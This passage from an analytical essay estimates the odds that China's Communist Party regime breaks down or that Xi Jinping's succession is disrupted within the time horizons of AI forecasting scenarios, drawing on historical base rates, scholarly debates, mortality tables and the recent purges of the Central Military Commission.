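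Levitsky and Way expect the advantage to fade as the founding generation dies. In 1989, veterans of the Long March, the communists' retreat across China in the 1930s, helped unite the leadership behind using force against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. Those veterans have since died, and Xi Jinping's generation did not fight in the revolution.

### Party rule or Xi's rule

China may no longer count as a party regime. Shirk (2018) argued in *China in Xi's "New Era"* that Xi was returning the country to personal rule after decades of collective leadership. She treated this as a serious loss. When Jiang Zemin retired as general secretary in 2002, he became the first ruler of a communist country to leave office without dying or falling to a coup. His successor, Hu Jintao, also retired on time. Shirk considered such regular handovers the most important source of the party's staying power.

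Geddes and colleagues identify personalist rule using questions such as who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. Xi's purge of the Central Military Commission bears on both of these, and the answers to some of the questions would now point towards classifying his rule as personalist.

On the other hand, a typical personalist regime has no institution that could outlive its leader, while China has the party. Mao and Stalin both ruled personally over communist parties that stayed in power after they died. Geddes and colleagues allow for hybrids, and a hybrid of party and personal rule seems the fairest description of Xi's China, but it is also the description for which a base rate is hardest to find. The label matters because the short median life of personalist and military regimes implies an annual hazard several times higher than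 that of revolutionary regimes.

### Why the length of a scenario matters

Converting an annual hazard into the risk over a whole scenario takes one formula. If *h* is the hazard, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of surviving *n* years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of breakdown at some point in those years is whatever is left:

P = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

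If a regime had a 1.5 percent chance of breaking down each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, its chance of breaking down would be about 6 percent over four years (1 − 0.985^4) and about 19 percent over 14 years.

Historical data give several alternatives to the illustrative annual rate of breakdown. The 18 revolutionary regimes in the main data set of Lachapelle and colleagues had ruled for about 700 years combined by 2015, and nine had broken down, a rate of about 1.3 percent a year. The study's full sample had 300 breakdowns in 5,723 regime-years, or 5.2 percent a year. For other groups of regimes, the rate can be estimated from the median lifespan. If the risk of breakdown is constant, a median of 23 years implies about 3 percent a year, and a median of eight years implies about 8.3 percent.

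| Regimes used for comparison | Annual hazard | Over 2 years | Over 4 years | Over 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figure | 1.5% | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| Revolutionary regimes since 1900 | 1.3% | 3% | 5% | 17% |
| Party regimes, assuming a median life of 23 years | 3.0% | 6% | 11% | 35% |
| All autocracies since 1900 | 5.2% | 10% | 19% | 53% |
| Military and personalist regimes, median life of 8 years | 8.3% | 16% | 29% | 70% |

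The three time spans roughly match the time left in Anthropic's futures, in *AI 2027*, and in *AI 2040*, respectively. The rows for revolutionary and party regimes are the most relevant to China. In those rows, the risk of breakdown over Anthropic's horizon is 3 to 6 percent, low enough that an author can reasonably leave it out of the main storyline. Over the period of *AI 2040*, the same hazards imply a risk between about one in six and one in three. That is too high to leave unmentioned, particularly in a plan whose central agreement needs a Chinese government to keep it.

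These numbers are rough because the formula wrongly assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the last. The risk is probably higher than usual in a year when a leader dies, and the collapses of 1989 to 1991 show that breakdowns can spread from country to country. If Levitsky and Way are right that revolutionary regimes weaken with age, a rate averaged over their whole lives is too low for a regime that is now 77 years old. China's wealth and the reach of its police could lower the risk, as could AI if it makes the party's control cheaper or more thorough.

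China's own record is not enough to show which hazard is right. The chance of a regime lasting 77 years is 31 percent with an annual hazard of 1.5 percent, about 10 percent with a hazard of 3 percent, and about 86 percent with a hazard of 0.2 percent. The Communist Party's survival in power since 1949 therefore makes the average rate for all autocracies look much too high for China, but it fits a very secure regime and a less secure one that has been moderately lucky almost equally well. There is also a selection effect, since nobody would be writing AI scenarios about the party if it had already fallen.

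### The argument over resilience

Using a base rate means treating China as an average member of some group. Specialists on China have argued for more than twenty years about whether it is sturdier or weaker than average, and most of them start from Nathan's essay *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003).

Andrew Nathan was among the many scholars who had expected the party to fall after the Tiananmen crisis of 1989. Theory held that authoritarian systems were fragile because they lacked legitimacy, relied too much on force, concentrated too many decisions at the top and put persons above rules. Nathan thought China had escaped through institutionalisation, by which he meant that written and unwritten rules increasingly governed what its leaders did. He had four kinds of evidence:

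- Succession had become orderly. Hu Jintao had been heir apparent for ten years when he took over in 2002, Jiang had not chosen him, and the army played no part in the decision.
- Merit counted for more in promotions. In 1980 Deng Xiaoping told the party to find able, educated officials of about 40, and Hu and several of his colleagues rose through the system that followed. Factions could still push their own people, but only from a short list of officials who had performed well for two decades.
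- Institutions had separate jobs. Economic specialists in the State Council ran economic policy with less and less interference from the party's ideologists.
- The public still accepted the regime. In a national survey in 1993, 94.1 percent of respondents agreed that people should trust and obey the government because it ultimately serves their interests.

Nathan said it was uncertain whether the 2002 handover would set a pattern. He thought the rules held partly because no leader was powerful enough to upset them, a condition that no longer applies. He also wrote that Jiang would hand over the chair of the Central Military Commission in March 2003, but Jiang kept it until 2004.

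Gilley, who had just written a book with Nathan, replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy*. In *China's Changing of the Guard* (2003), he accepted that the party had built real institutions in the 1990s but judged them far short of what a rapidly modernising country needed. Corruption, misgovernment and instability were still widespread.

The political scientist Minxin Pei developed the pessimistic case at greater length in his 2006 book *China's Trapped Transition*. He argued that the party could not finish its market reforms because it needed state banks, state companies and monopolies to reward its supporters. Local officials, meanwhile, used their posts to enrich themselves. Pei thought this was more likely to cause a long decline in the state's ability to govern than a sudden collapse. In a 2012 essay he argued that the methods that had kept the party in power since 1989,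 chiefly growth, selective repression and the recruitment of new elites, were becoming less effective.

David Shambaugh, another leading specialist, changed his mind. His 2008 book described the party as decaying in some ways but also adapting, after closely studying the Soviet collapse. In March 2015 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the final phase of communist rule had begun. He cited rich Chinese moving their families and money abroad, officials who seemed to profess loyalty without conviction, corruption, stalled economic reform, and tighter repression, which he saw as a sign of insecurity.

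Many of these signs are compatible with a secure regime. A government may repress more because it is frightened or because it has become better at repression, and wealthy people also leave countries whose governments are in no danger. Pei's mechanism is more convincing because it explains why the problems would persist, but slow decay can last for decades, so the mechanism is little help in predicting whether the party will still be in power in any particular year.

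The end of presidential term limits in 2018 was a poor test of Nathan's theory because the participants in the debate agreed so little on what the theory said. In *Authoritarian Resilience Revisited* (Fewsmith and Nathan, 2019), Joseph Fewsmith argued that China's politics had never really been institutionalised. The more important posts, general secretary and chair of the Central Military Commission, never had term limits. Fewsmith also looked at why leaders had made the rules. In 1997 the party introduced a retirement age of 70, which forced out Qiao Shi, a rival of Jiang's, while Jiang stayed on at 71. Five years later Jiang lowered the age limit, largely to remove another opponent, Li Ruihuan.

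Fewsmith argued that the party's strength comes from centralised leadership. It governs by setting tasks and passing them down through the ranks, and a leader can do that only with loyal subordinates in key posts. In his view, the party resisted strong independent rules because they would get in the way. Nathan replied that institutions and party norms are compatible, and that Xi had followed and even strengthened the institutions he inherited. He said that when Xi used the party's discipline inspectors against his rivals, he was using an established body with accepted procedures. Fewsmith answered that no leader since Mao's death had used it in that way to purge political enemies.

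If Shirk is right that regular succession was the main source of the party's resilience, the annual risk of collapse rose when Xi ended regular succession, and estimates based on the party's past are too low. If Fewsmith is right that the rules had never restrained a strong leader, the party lost much less by abandoning them. Xi's third term as general secretary, which he took in 2022 at 69, favours Fewsmith's view of the rules, because the party's supposed norms did not stop him. But there will be little evidence on whether the end of regular succession has weakened the party until Xi has to be replaced.

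### The record of collapse forecasts

Forecasts of the party's fall have a poor record. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the lawyer and commentator Gordon Chang gave the People's Republic five years, or perhaps ten. He expected it to fall because its state banks were insolvent and joining the World Trade Organization would expose it to foreign competition. At the end of 2011 he conceded that he had been wrong and moved the date to 2012. The political scientist Larry Diamond wrote in 2013 of a "70-year itch", because one-party rule in the Soviet Union and Mexico had ended after seventy-odd years. One-party rule in China has since passed the Soviet Union's 74 years. Shambaugh gave no date, so his forecast can't strictly fail, but more than eleven years have passed since he said the final phase had begun.

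After the protests of November 2022, the government abandoned its zero-Covid policy, and there was a shorter wave of speculation among some commentators about whether Xi was losing his grip on power. In ChinaFile's *Where Does Xi Jinping Go from Here?* (2023), Neil Thomas doubted that he was, because Xi had greatly strengthened his position at the party congress a month before the protests. Nearly four years later, Thomas's judgement looks right.

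These results are weaker evidence for stability than they seem. With an annual hazard of 1.5 percent, the party would have a 14 percent chance of falling in any given ten years, so someone who knew nothing about China and always predicted survival would be right about 86 percent of the time. The failed forecasts count against forecasters who called an early collapse nearly certain, but very little against someone who had put the risk at one in seven.

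Most specialists in the 1980s thought the Soviet regime was old and corrupt, but few expected it to disappear, as Anderson recalls in a review of Levitsky and Way's book on revolutionary regimes. It had survived famine, purges and the German invasion of 1941, but fell in peacetime after Mikhail Gorbachev introduced reforms that he hoped would save it. The dissident Andrei Amalrik did predict a collapse, in a 1970 essay that asked whether the country would survive until 1984, but he thought a war with China would cause it.

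Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist at Tulane University, told Weiss in *China celebrates 70 years of communist rule* that scholars had reached no consensus on why some communist regimes fell and others did not. His own list of factors that make collapse much more likely includes a hostile international environment and defections from the elite. Such lists help in deciding what to watch, but an elite defection may come only days before a regime collapses.

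### Hidden opposition

The economist Timur Kuran offered a reason why experts keep failing to forecast the collapse of these regimes, which he called preference falsification. People under a repressive government hide what they really think, so nobody, including the government's opponents, knows how much opposition there is. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must be openly opposed before he or she will join in. Someone with a threshold of zero will protest alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 percent will wait until half the country has done so.

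Kuran's 1991 article on the East European revolutions illustrates this with a society of ten people, whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The person with a threshold of 0 protests, which makes 10 percent of the population. Everyone else's threshold is higher than that, so the protest stops growing and the regime looks secure. Now suppose a bad encounter with the police lowers one person's threshold from 20 to 10. That person joins, which brings the total to 20 percent, enough for the other person with a threshold of 20 to join. Each new protester then brings in the next, until nine of the ten are protesting.

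A tiny private change has brought down the government, and no observer could have predicted it. If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same change would have led to a protest of only two people. Two countries can therefore look identical from outside, experience the same shock and have opposite outcomes.

Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Only 5 percent said that a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution, and 76 percent said it had completely surprised them.

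In a 2024 article in the *China Quarterly*, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found evidence that Chinese people hide their views too, which weakens one of Nathan's arguments. When they asked directly about the party, more than 90 percent of respondents expressed support, much as in the survey Nathan had used. Support fell to between 50 and 70 percent in list experiments, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so that nobody can tell which ones. The researchers consider even that an upper limit, because some respondents may not have trusted the method. Support of 50 to 70 percent would still be comfortable for many elected governments.

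Kuran's theory explains surprises well in hindsight but cannot be used to predict the next one, because thresholds are invisible. It also focuses on the public, though much depends on what the rulers do. China had something like the cascade he describes in the spring of 1989, when protests spread across the country within weeks. The party survived because its leaders ordered the army to shoot and most units obeyed. In 2022 protests again spread quickly from city to city, and the leaders gave up a policy instead. Censors and police also make a cascade harder to start by working to keep people from learning that others share their discontent.

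Kuran's argument weakens confident predictions of both collapse and survival. Chang had no good way of knowing that the end was near, and quiet streets are poor evidence that the party is unshakeable, because they would look the same a month before a revolution. The argument is less of a problem for base rates. Seismologists can't predict the day of an earthquake, but they can estimate how many a region will have in a century. For a scenario writer, an estimated 1 to 3 percent chance of collapse each year is more defensible than a specific date or a probability of zero.

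### A plan that assumes collapse

In July 2025 the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, published *China after Communism* (Yu, 2025), a collection of essays that tries to prepare for the party's fall without predicting it. Its editor, Miles Yu, who advised the US secretary of state on China during the first Trump administration, calls a sudden collapse "not entirely unthinkable" but gives no probability. The nine chapters assume a collapse and discuss what the United States should do next. Their topics include the use of American special forces to help stabilise the country, the seizure of suspected bioweapons laboratories, the future of the army and secret police, and a convention to write a new constitution. Chang contributed the chapter on Chinese assets in America.

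The method is sound, and close to what Dewar recommends for assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. The content is less cautious, since most of the later chapters prepare for a transition to constitutional democracy in which provisional authorities welcome American help. Data collected by Geddes and colleagues suggest that a party regime's breakdown is likely to involve force, and that forced breakdowns usually lead to another autocracy. A new military or nationalist government might well treat foreign special forces as invaders. None of the nine chapters is about AI, so the plan does not consider who would control China's most advanced models and data centres during the collapse.

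## Succession after Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping will eventually leave office whether or not the party ever falls, so a change of leader is the most predictable political event that AI scenarios leave out. At most a small circle in Beijing knows when it will happen or who will succeed him.

### Fourteen years in office and no heir

Xi is 73 and has been general secretary since November 2012, longer than either Jiang Zemin or Hu Jintao. The Central Committee's plenum of 26 to 29 October 2026 dealt mainly with party discipline. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), an agency report from the plenum's last day, describes the meeting as effectively a prelude to a fourth term. The China scholar Xulio Ríos told the agency that he expects Xi to stay on, and that the lack of a named successor makes this more likely but not certain. On 7 November the party announced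 how it will choose the 2,360 delegates to the 21st national congress. Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026) discusses at some length how candidates will be screened for political reliability, but doesn't mention who will lead.

A fourth term would run until 2032, when Xi will be 79. Ríos names one person to watch, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and Standing Committee member who used to be Xi's chief of staff, but sees no conclusive sign that Xi is preparing him for the top job. Ding is 64 and would be 70 by the 2032 congress, so he is a plausible replacement in an emergency but a less obvious leader for the 2030s.

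A longer-term heir would probably come from a younger group. In *How Will the Next Generation of Chinese Leaders Reconcile Effective Governance*, Wu expects officials born in the 1970s to rise faster in the reshuffles around the 2027 congress. *In China, a forbidden question looms, who leads after Xi?* in The New York Times notes that most of them still have to prove themselves and win Xi's trust. Xi spent five years on the Standing Committee as heir apparent before he took over. On the same pattern, a handover could come in 2032 if a younger official joins the committee in 2027, or in 2037, when Xi will be 84, if none does. According to China Leadership Monitor, Xi might start grooming someone during his fourth term.

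Predictions about who will succeed Xi have a poor record. In 2017 *Foreign Policy* reported that Xi had already picked Chen Min'er as his successor, but Chen has never reached the Standing Committee. Sun Zhengcai and Hu Chunhua, who had also seemed likely to become top leaders, dropped out of contention the same year, Sun because he was arrested and Hu because he missed a promotion.

Rumours that Xi is losing power have so far proved unreliable. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a wave of them in July 2025 and found most to be provably false. It found no visible sign that his personal authority had eroded, but predicted that the unsettled succession would weaken his position over time.

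### Why a secure leader does not name an heir

The political scientist John Herz described what is often called the crown-prince problem in a 1952 article on succession in dictatorships, and the economist Gordon Tullock developed the idea in his 1987 book *Autocracy*.

Officials support a leader partly for what they expect to receive in later years. When the leader is old and has no clear successor, loyalty to him may earn them nothing after his death, so they have reason to build their own alliances and prepare for a fight. The leader can reassure them by naming an heir, but officials will then start to court the heir, who gains followers and would also gain from the leader's early departure. The heir also has reason to act soon, because the leader can change his mind. The leader is therefore tempted to pick someone weak, or to weaken whoever he has picked. A weak heir poses little threat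 to the leader but may not keep power for long after the leader dies.

Asia Society's *Xi Jinping’s Succession Dilemma* applies the argument to Xi and adds some complications. If Xi chose one close ally, the others might resent being passed over. Choosing an outsider could alarm all of them and give them a reason to unite. An heir would also give insiders someone to rally around in a crisis, even if he only followed orders. In October 2026, three Asia Society analysts wrote that by naming an heir, Xi would give power to a subordinate "whose decisions he cannot fully control or predict", as quoted by Infobae.

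Leaving office is dangerous for autocrats, since many end up in exile, in prison or dead. As McGregor and Blanchette (2021) point out in *After Xi*, Xi's anti-corruption campaign has made him hundreds of powerful enemies, so he would need a successor both loyal enough to protect him and strong enough to do it.

Succession plans have recently backfired on other authoritarian leaders, and *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) describes several of these cases. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but remained chair of the security council. During mass protests in January 2022, the successor took that post from him and arrested his allies. In Egypt, Hosni Mubarak's plan to pass power to his son helped turn the elite against him before the 2011 revolution. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be clearing the way for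 his wife.

The journalist Chun Han Wong makes the best case that Xi will still arrange an orderly succession. Xi wants his programme to outlive him, and a power struggle would put it at risk. Asia Society accepts the motive but thinks naming an heir could do Xi too much political harm. It expects him to delay, and perhaps to change his mind more than once. That seems the better guess, since naming an heir would hurt Xi while he is in office, and most of the harm from not naming one would fall on other people after he has gone.

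A fixed succession rule can ease the problem because it takes the choice away from the leader. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell tested this in a 2014 study of 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Rivals deposed fewer monarchs in states where the eldest son inherited. An eldest son is usually young enough to wait, and the nobles know whom to support. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found that succession rules also reduce coup attempts in modern dictatorships by giving ambitious insiders a reason to wait.

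China's custom of two terms and retirement at 68 was a partial substitute, but Xi set it aside. Restoring it would help only if officials believed the next strong leader would respect it. The European evidence also may not apply well to China, since a party general secretary cannot produce an uncontested heir by having a child, and rulers who were already secure may have found it easier to adopt a firm succession rule.

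### What happens when autocrats die in office

Most dictatorships survive a leader's death in office. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examines all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to a summary from the authors' university, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the regime remained intact through the following year in 87 percent of cases. After other kinds of exit, including coups, civil wars and foreign intervention, the figure was 43 percent.

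Their explanation is that a dictator who dies of natural causes in office has usually kept the loyalty of the people around him, and that those people have a strong incentive to agree on a successor quickly because they want to keep their privileges.

Comparing a leader's death with other exits makes death look somewhat safer for the regime than it is, because a revolution that removes a leader often removes the regime in the same week. An ordinary year is a more useful comparison. About 5 percent of the autocracies in Lachapelle and colleagues' data broke down in a typical year, which would be 5 to 10 percent over the one to two years that "through the following year" covers. The 13 percent of regimes that fell after a leader's death is slightly higher. The two data sets differ and 79 cases is a small number, so the evidence is consistent with a modest extra risk or almost none.

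The same two scholars later studied leaders who had ruled for at least 20 years, using a sample of 123 regimes and 181 leaders between 1992 and 2019 that excluded monarchies. Death in office was the most common exit, at 31 percent, followed by popular revolts at 24 percent and coups at 10 percent. Among personalist leaders aged 65 or over, half died in office. In the year after a long-serving leader left by any route, the old regime survived in 45 percent of cases, a new autocracy replaced it in 31 percent, and democracy followed in 24 percent. Democracy followed only 8 percent of exits by personalist leaders aged 65 or over.

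Xi will not reach 20 years in power until November 2032, so he is not yet in this group. He fits better into a smaller one that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe, the 13 authoritarian leaders who successfully extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009. Twelve of them stayed in power for at least another decade, died in office, or both. The exception, Ben Ali of Tunisia, fell to a revolt seven years after his extension. These cases give some reason to expect Xi to stay for a long time, but 13 are too few to support a forecast.

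#### How much a new leader changes

A regime can survive its leader's death and still behave very differently afterwards. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tries to measure how much individual leaders affect economic growth. Comparing growth before and after every change of leader would be misleading, because slumps can cause leaders to lose power. The paper therefore uses only leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the economy. Between 1945 and 2000 there were 57 such leaders whose countries had usable growth data.

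For each death they compared average growth in the *T* years before with average growth in the *T* years after. If leaders made no difference, the gap between the two averages would vary only because growth is erratic, with a variance of 2σ²/*T*, where σ² is the normal year-to-year variance of growth in that country. If leaders matter, the variance is larger:

2σ²/*T* + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

Here θ is the effect on growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. The gaps were too large to fit the first formula. Jones and Olken estimated θ at 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, assuming that successive leaders' quality is uncorrelated (ρ = 0).

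The effect appeared in autocracies but not in democracies, and it was strongest where the leader faced few constraints. Monetary policy also changed after leaders died, while the evidence on trade and fiscal policy was ambiguous. The data showed no unusual change in wars, but wars are rare enough that a real change could easily have gone undetected.

China is one of the 57 cases. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* (Jones 2008) reports that growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death, but warns that a single case may be coincidence. The method also does not predict the direction of change, and *Leader Value Added* notes that it reveals little about any particular leader. In the formula's (1 − ρ) term, ρ will be close to one if Xi installs a successor who thinks as he does, and little will change. If rivals choose his successor after his death, a larger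 change is more likely, for better or worse.

How a leader dies also seems to matter. In a later study, Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. When an autocrat was killed, transitions to democracy were about three times as common as usual. The chance of democratization may therefore differ between a scenario in which the leader is assassinated and one in which he dies of a heart attack.

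### Successions in China since Mao

#### 1976 to 1978

Mao Zedong changed his chosen successor several times. Red Guards beat Liu Shaoqi, who died in captivity in 1969. Lin Biao died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. Mao then considered Wang Hongwen, but settled on the little-known Hua Guofeng five months before dying in September 1976. Within a month, Hua and his allies arrested the Gang of Four, the radical group around Mao's widow, with the help of the unit that guarded the party's leaders. Hua held all the top posts, but by the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping had outmanoeuvred him.

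This is the closest precedent for a succession after Xi, and it supports the durability assumption. Party rule survived the death of a far more dominant leader than Xi, at the end of a decade of chaos, and the losers of the power struggle did not start a civil war. It is weaker evidence for party unity, since it took about two years to establish who was in charge. Policy then changed enormously. Ajirotutu and colleagues write that the party has never permanently lost a supreme leader to a political crisis, but that is true only if Hua does not count as one.

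A succession dispute today might not end as peacefully as the one Deng won. Deng was a veteran of the revolution with close ties to the army's commanders, and other elders could broker a settlement. Joseph Torigian, whose history of the period Asia Society draws on, concludes that personal prestige, control of the security forces and skill at manipulating procedure decided the outcome. No living Chinese politician apart from Xi has that kind of prestige.

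#### Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang

Deng never became general secretary. He put Hu Yaobang in the post and forced him out in January 1987, after student protests that party elders blamed on Hu's leniency. Zhao Ziyang replaced Hu but lost the post in 1989 because he opposed using martial law against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square. He spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

The party's top office formally changed hands twice in two and a half years, but the country had the same ruler throughout, so neither removal shows what happens when the real leader goes. They do show how vulnerable an heir is, and how a succession dispute can combine with public anger. The 1989 protests began as mourning for Hu, who had died that April, and became far more dangerous once the leadership was openly divided over how to respond.

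#### 2002 and 2012

The two peaceful handovers, from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao and from Hu to Xi, show that the party can change its leader on schedule. But the first was incomplete because Jiang delayed giving up the chairmanship of the military commission. Much writing about the party's resilience therefore relied on one full example of orderly succession and one partial one.

The conditions for these handovers were also unusual. Hu Jintao was Deng's choice, which Jiang could not easily overturn. In 2007 a straw poll of senior officials reportedly helped Xi beat Li Keqiang, and Xi has since abolished such polls. Neither Jiang nor Hu dominated the party as Xi does. Even so, the 2012 handover involved a serious fight, in which the party brought down Xi's rival Bo Xilai and later Bo's supporter Zhou Yongkang, who had run the security services. These handovers show that the party can manage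 a succession when it has a named heir and a fairly weak incumbent, but it now has neither.

### The chance that Xi dies by 2028, 2032 or 2040

In American life tables from just before the Covid pandemic, a man of 73 has about a 3 percent chance of dying within a year. That chance rises by roughly a tenth with each year of age, reaching about 6 percent at 80 and 10 percent at 85. Rates for Chinese men as a whole are somewhat higher, but Xi lives in much better conditions than most of them.

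These yearly chances compound over a scenario as the annual hazard of regime breakdown does, except that the rate rises each year. For the two years to the end of 2028, the combined chance is 1 − 0.97 × 0.967, or about 6 percent. The table extends the calculation and repeats it with lower death rates.

| Death rates | By end of 2028 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average man of his age | 6% | 21% | 58% |
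| 30 percent below average | 4% | 15% | 45% |
| Half the average | 3% | 11% | 35% |

Xi should live longer than the average man his age. He has excellent medical care, and people still working full time at 73 are healthier than their age group as a whole, which includes people who are already seriously ill. Deng lived to 92 and Jiang to 96. But Li Keqiang died at 68, a few months after he stepped down as premier, and McGregor and Blanchette noted in 2021 that Xi had been a smoker, was overweight and had a stressful job. The middle row seems a reasonable central guess, though nobody outside Beijing has the medical information to show that it is more accurate than the other two.

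These estimates cover only death, which may come after retirement. They exclude strokes, dementia and other illnesses that could leave a leader alive but unable to govern. If such illnesses raised the risk by half, an assumption used only for illustration, the middle estimate for 2032 would rise from 15 to about 22 percent.

Assuming that Xi remains leader is a safe simplification in a story that ends in 2028. By 2040, the odds that he is still leader are close to even based on mortality alone, before counting retirement or removal. The chance that Xi dies and the regime then falls is much smaller. Multiplying the middle row by 13 percent, the share of regimes that did not last through the year after a leader's death, gives about 2 percent by 2032 and 6 percent by 2040. A succession branch therefore mainly tests the unity assumption.

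### Setting down the branch

McGregor and Blanchette described four scenarios: retirement at the 2022 congress, a planned retirement in 2027 or 2032, a leadership challenge or coup, and sudden death or incapacity. They did not say which was most likely. Xi's third term ruled out the first, and a retirement in 2027 now looks very unlikely, but the remaining scenarios are still useful.

Sudden death or disabling illness is the best trigger for most purposes. It requires no conspiracy, and it can happen in any year of the story regardless of other events. That independence is also why Jones and Olken could use leaders' deaths as a natural experiment. A coup is harder to fit into the story. McGregor and Blanchette thought one exceedingly unlikely without a systemic crisis, so a writer who wants a coup has to establish that crisis first.

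| Variant | What happens | Time until one person is clearly in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Planned handover | Xi gives an heir the party post in 2032 or later, and keeps the military chair or informal influence | None on paper, but years with two centres of power |
| Quick agreement | Xi dies, the Standing Committee agrees on one of its members, and a plenum elects him | Days or weeks |
| Contested succession | Xi dies, a compromise figure takes over, and rivals work to replace him | About two years |
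| Long incapacity | Xi is too ill to govern, and nobody has the authority to replace him | Months or years |
| Removal | Insiders force Xi out during an economic or military crisis | Depends on the crisis |

The two-year figure is based on what happened after Mao and Stalin died. After Stalin's death in March 1953, the new leadership arrested the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, within four months, and forced out Georgy Malenkov, Stalin's successor as premier, in February 1955. Two cases are weak evidence for the figure, but they are the two in which the dominant leader of a communist country of comparable size died with no strong heir and no settled rules for succession.

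The party's written rules leave it unclear who could start the process of choosing a successor if the general secretary died in office. A plenum of the Central Committee elects the general secretary from the members of the Standing Committee, but the Politburo convenes the plenum, and the general secretary convenes the Politburo. Asia Society suggests that whoever runs the party's central office could claim the right to call the first meeting, and would probably be among the first to learn of the death. It also calculates that if the Central Committee had its full 205 members, a bare quorum of 103 could elect a leader with 52 votes. Any real contender would want the appearance of unanimity and the support of the security forces before attempting such a vote.

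Incapacity may be worse for stability than death because neither of the two most important posts has a published procedure for it. Stalin lived for almost five days after his stroke while his colleagues plotted. Leonid Brezhnev was in declining health for years, and the Soviet government's performance worsened as he declined. A sick leader's supporters and opponents both have to prepare for his recovery as well as his death, and the officials who owe their careers to him have the most to fear.

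Writers should be wary of naming Xi's successor. According to an Asia Society essay from before the 2024 US election, officials with ties to Fujian province were best placed to use force in a succession, partly because two of them, He Weidong and Miao Hua, sat on the Central Military Commission. By the summer of 2025, He Weidong had disappeared from public view and Miao Hua had lost his post.

Asia Society expects economic policy to change more than foreign policy after the handover, and expects a larger break with Xi's policies if the country is in trouble when he leaves. It also warns that a new leader might want a show of force to prove he controls the army, as Deng arguably did by invading Vietnam in 1979. New leaders can also pull back from conflict, as Stalin's successors did when they agreed to an armistice in Korea less than five months after his death.

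#### Early signs

A planned handover should be visible well in advance. Both Hu Jintao and Xi became vice president and then a vice chair of the Central Military Commission before they took over. The appointment of a younger civilian as a vice chair of the commission would be the clearest sign that Xi had chosen a successor, and the 2027 party congress is the next natural occasion for that appointment.

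Signs of illness or a struggle are much harder to read. Ajirotutu and colleagues noted in 2025 that Xi was travelling less and sometimes sent written instructions to meetings he would once have chaired, which could mean failing stamina or simply more delegation. They also noted that the garrison protecting Beijing had gone four months without a commander, its longest vacancy since the early 1960s, though no coup followed. In September 2022, Xi was out of public view for about ten days while airlines cancelled more than 9,000 flights on a single day. Reports that he was under house arrest spread through the Indian media, as ChinaTalk recounts, but he began his third term a month later.

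If Xi died in office, the timing and outcome of the next party plenum would be more informative than rumours. A plenum within a few weeks that elected one person to both the party and military posts would point to a quick agreement. A long delay, or a decision to divide the two posts, would suggest that the succession was still contested.

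## Purges, factions and command of the army

Senior officials can turn on one another or on the top leader while he is still in office, not just in a succession struggle after he goes. Outsiders see such conflict in China mostly through purges. Since 2023 Xi Jinping has removed many of the generals he promoted, and specialists disagree about whether this makes him impossible to challenge or leaves him dangerously isolated.

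### The fall of the generals

After the party congress of October 2022 the Central Military Commission had seven members. It now has two.

| Member in 2022 | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice chairman | Under investigation in January 2026, expelled from the party in September |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Disappeared from view in March 2025, expelled in October |
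| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from March 2023 | Disappeared in August 2023, lost his posts in October, expelled in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Fell together with Zhang Youxia |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in November 2024, expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Vice chairman since October 2025, in the Politburo since October 2026 |

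The purge began in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. Xi replaced its commander and political commissar in the summer of 2023, and Li Shangfu, who had earlier run weapons procurement, vanished within weeks. At that stage it still looked like a limited corruption inquiry. Miao was a different kind of target, because his department handled officers' promotions. ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping's Purges Have Escalated. Here's Why They Are Unlikely to Stop* (2025) noted that he was the third general in charge of political and organisational work to fall under Xi. Three more members of the commission have now fallen, consistent with the forecast in the title.

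Zhang Youxia's case is the hardest to explain. His father and Xi's father served together in the civil war. He was one of the few serving generals with combat experience, from the 1979 war with Vietnam, and in 2022 Xi kept him on at 72, well past the usual retirement age. The defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang and Liu in January 2026. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that on 28 August both men lost their seats on the state commission, which duplicates the party one. The party leadership expelled them on 21 September.

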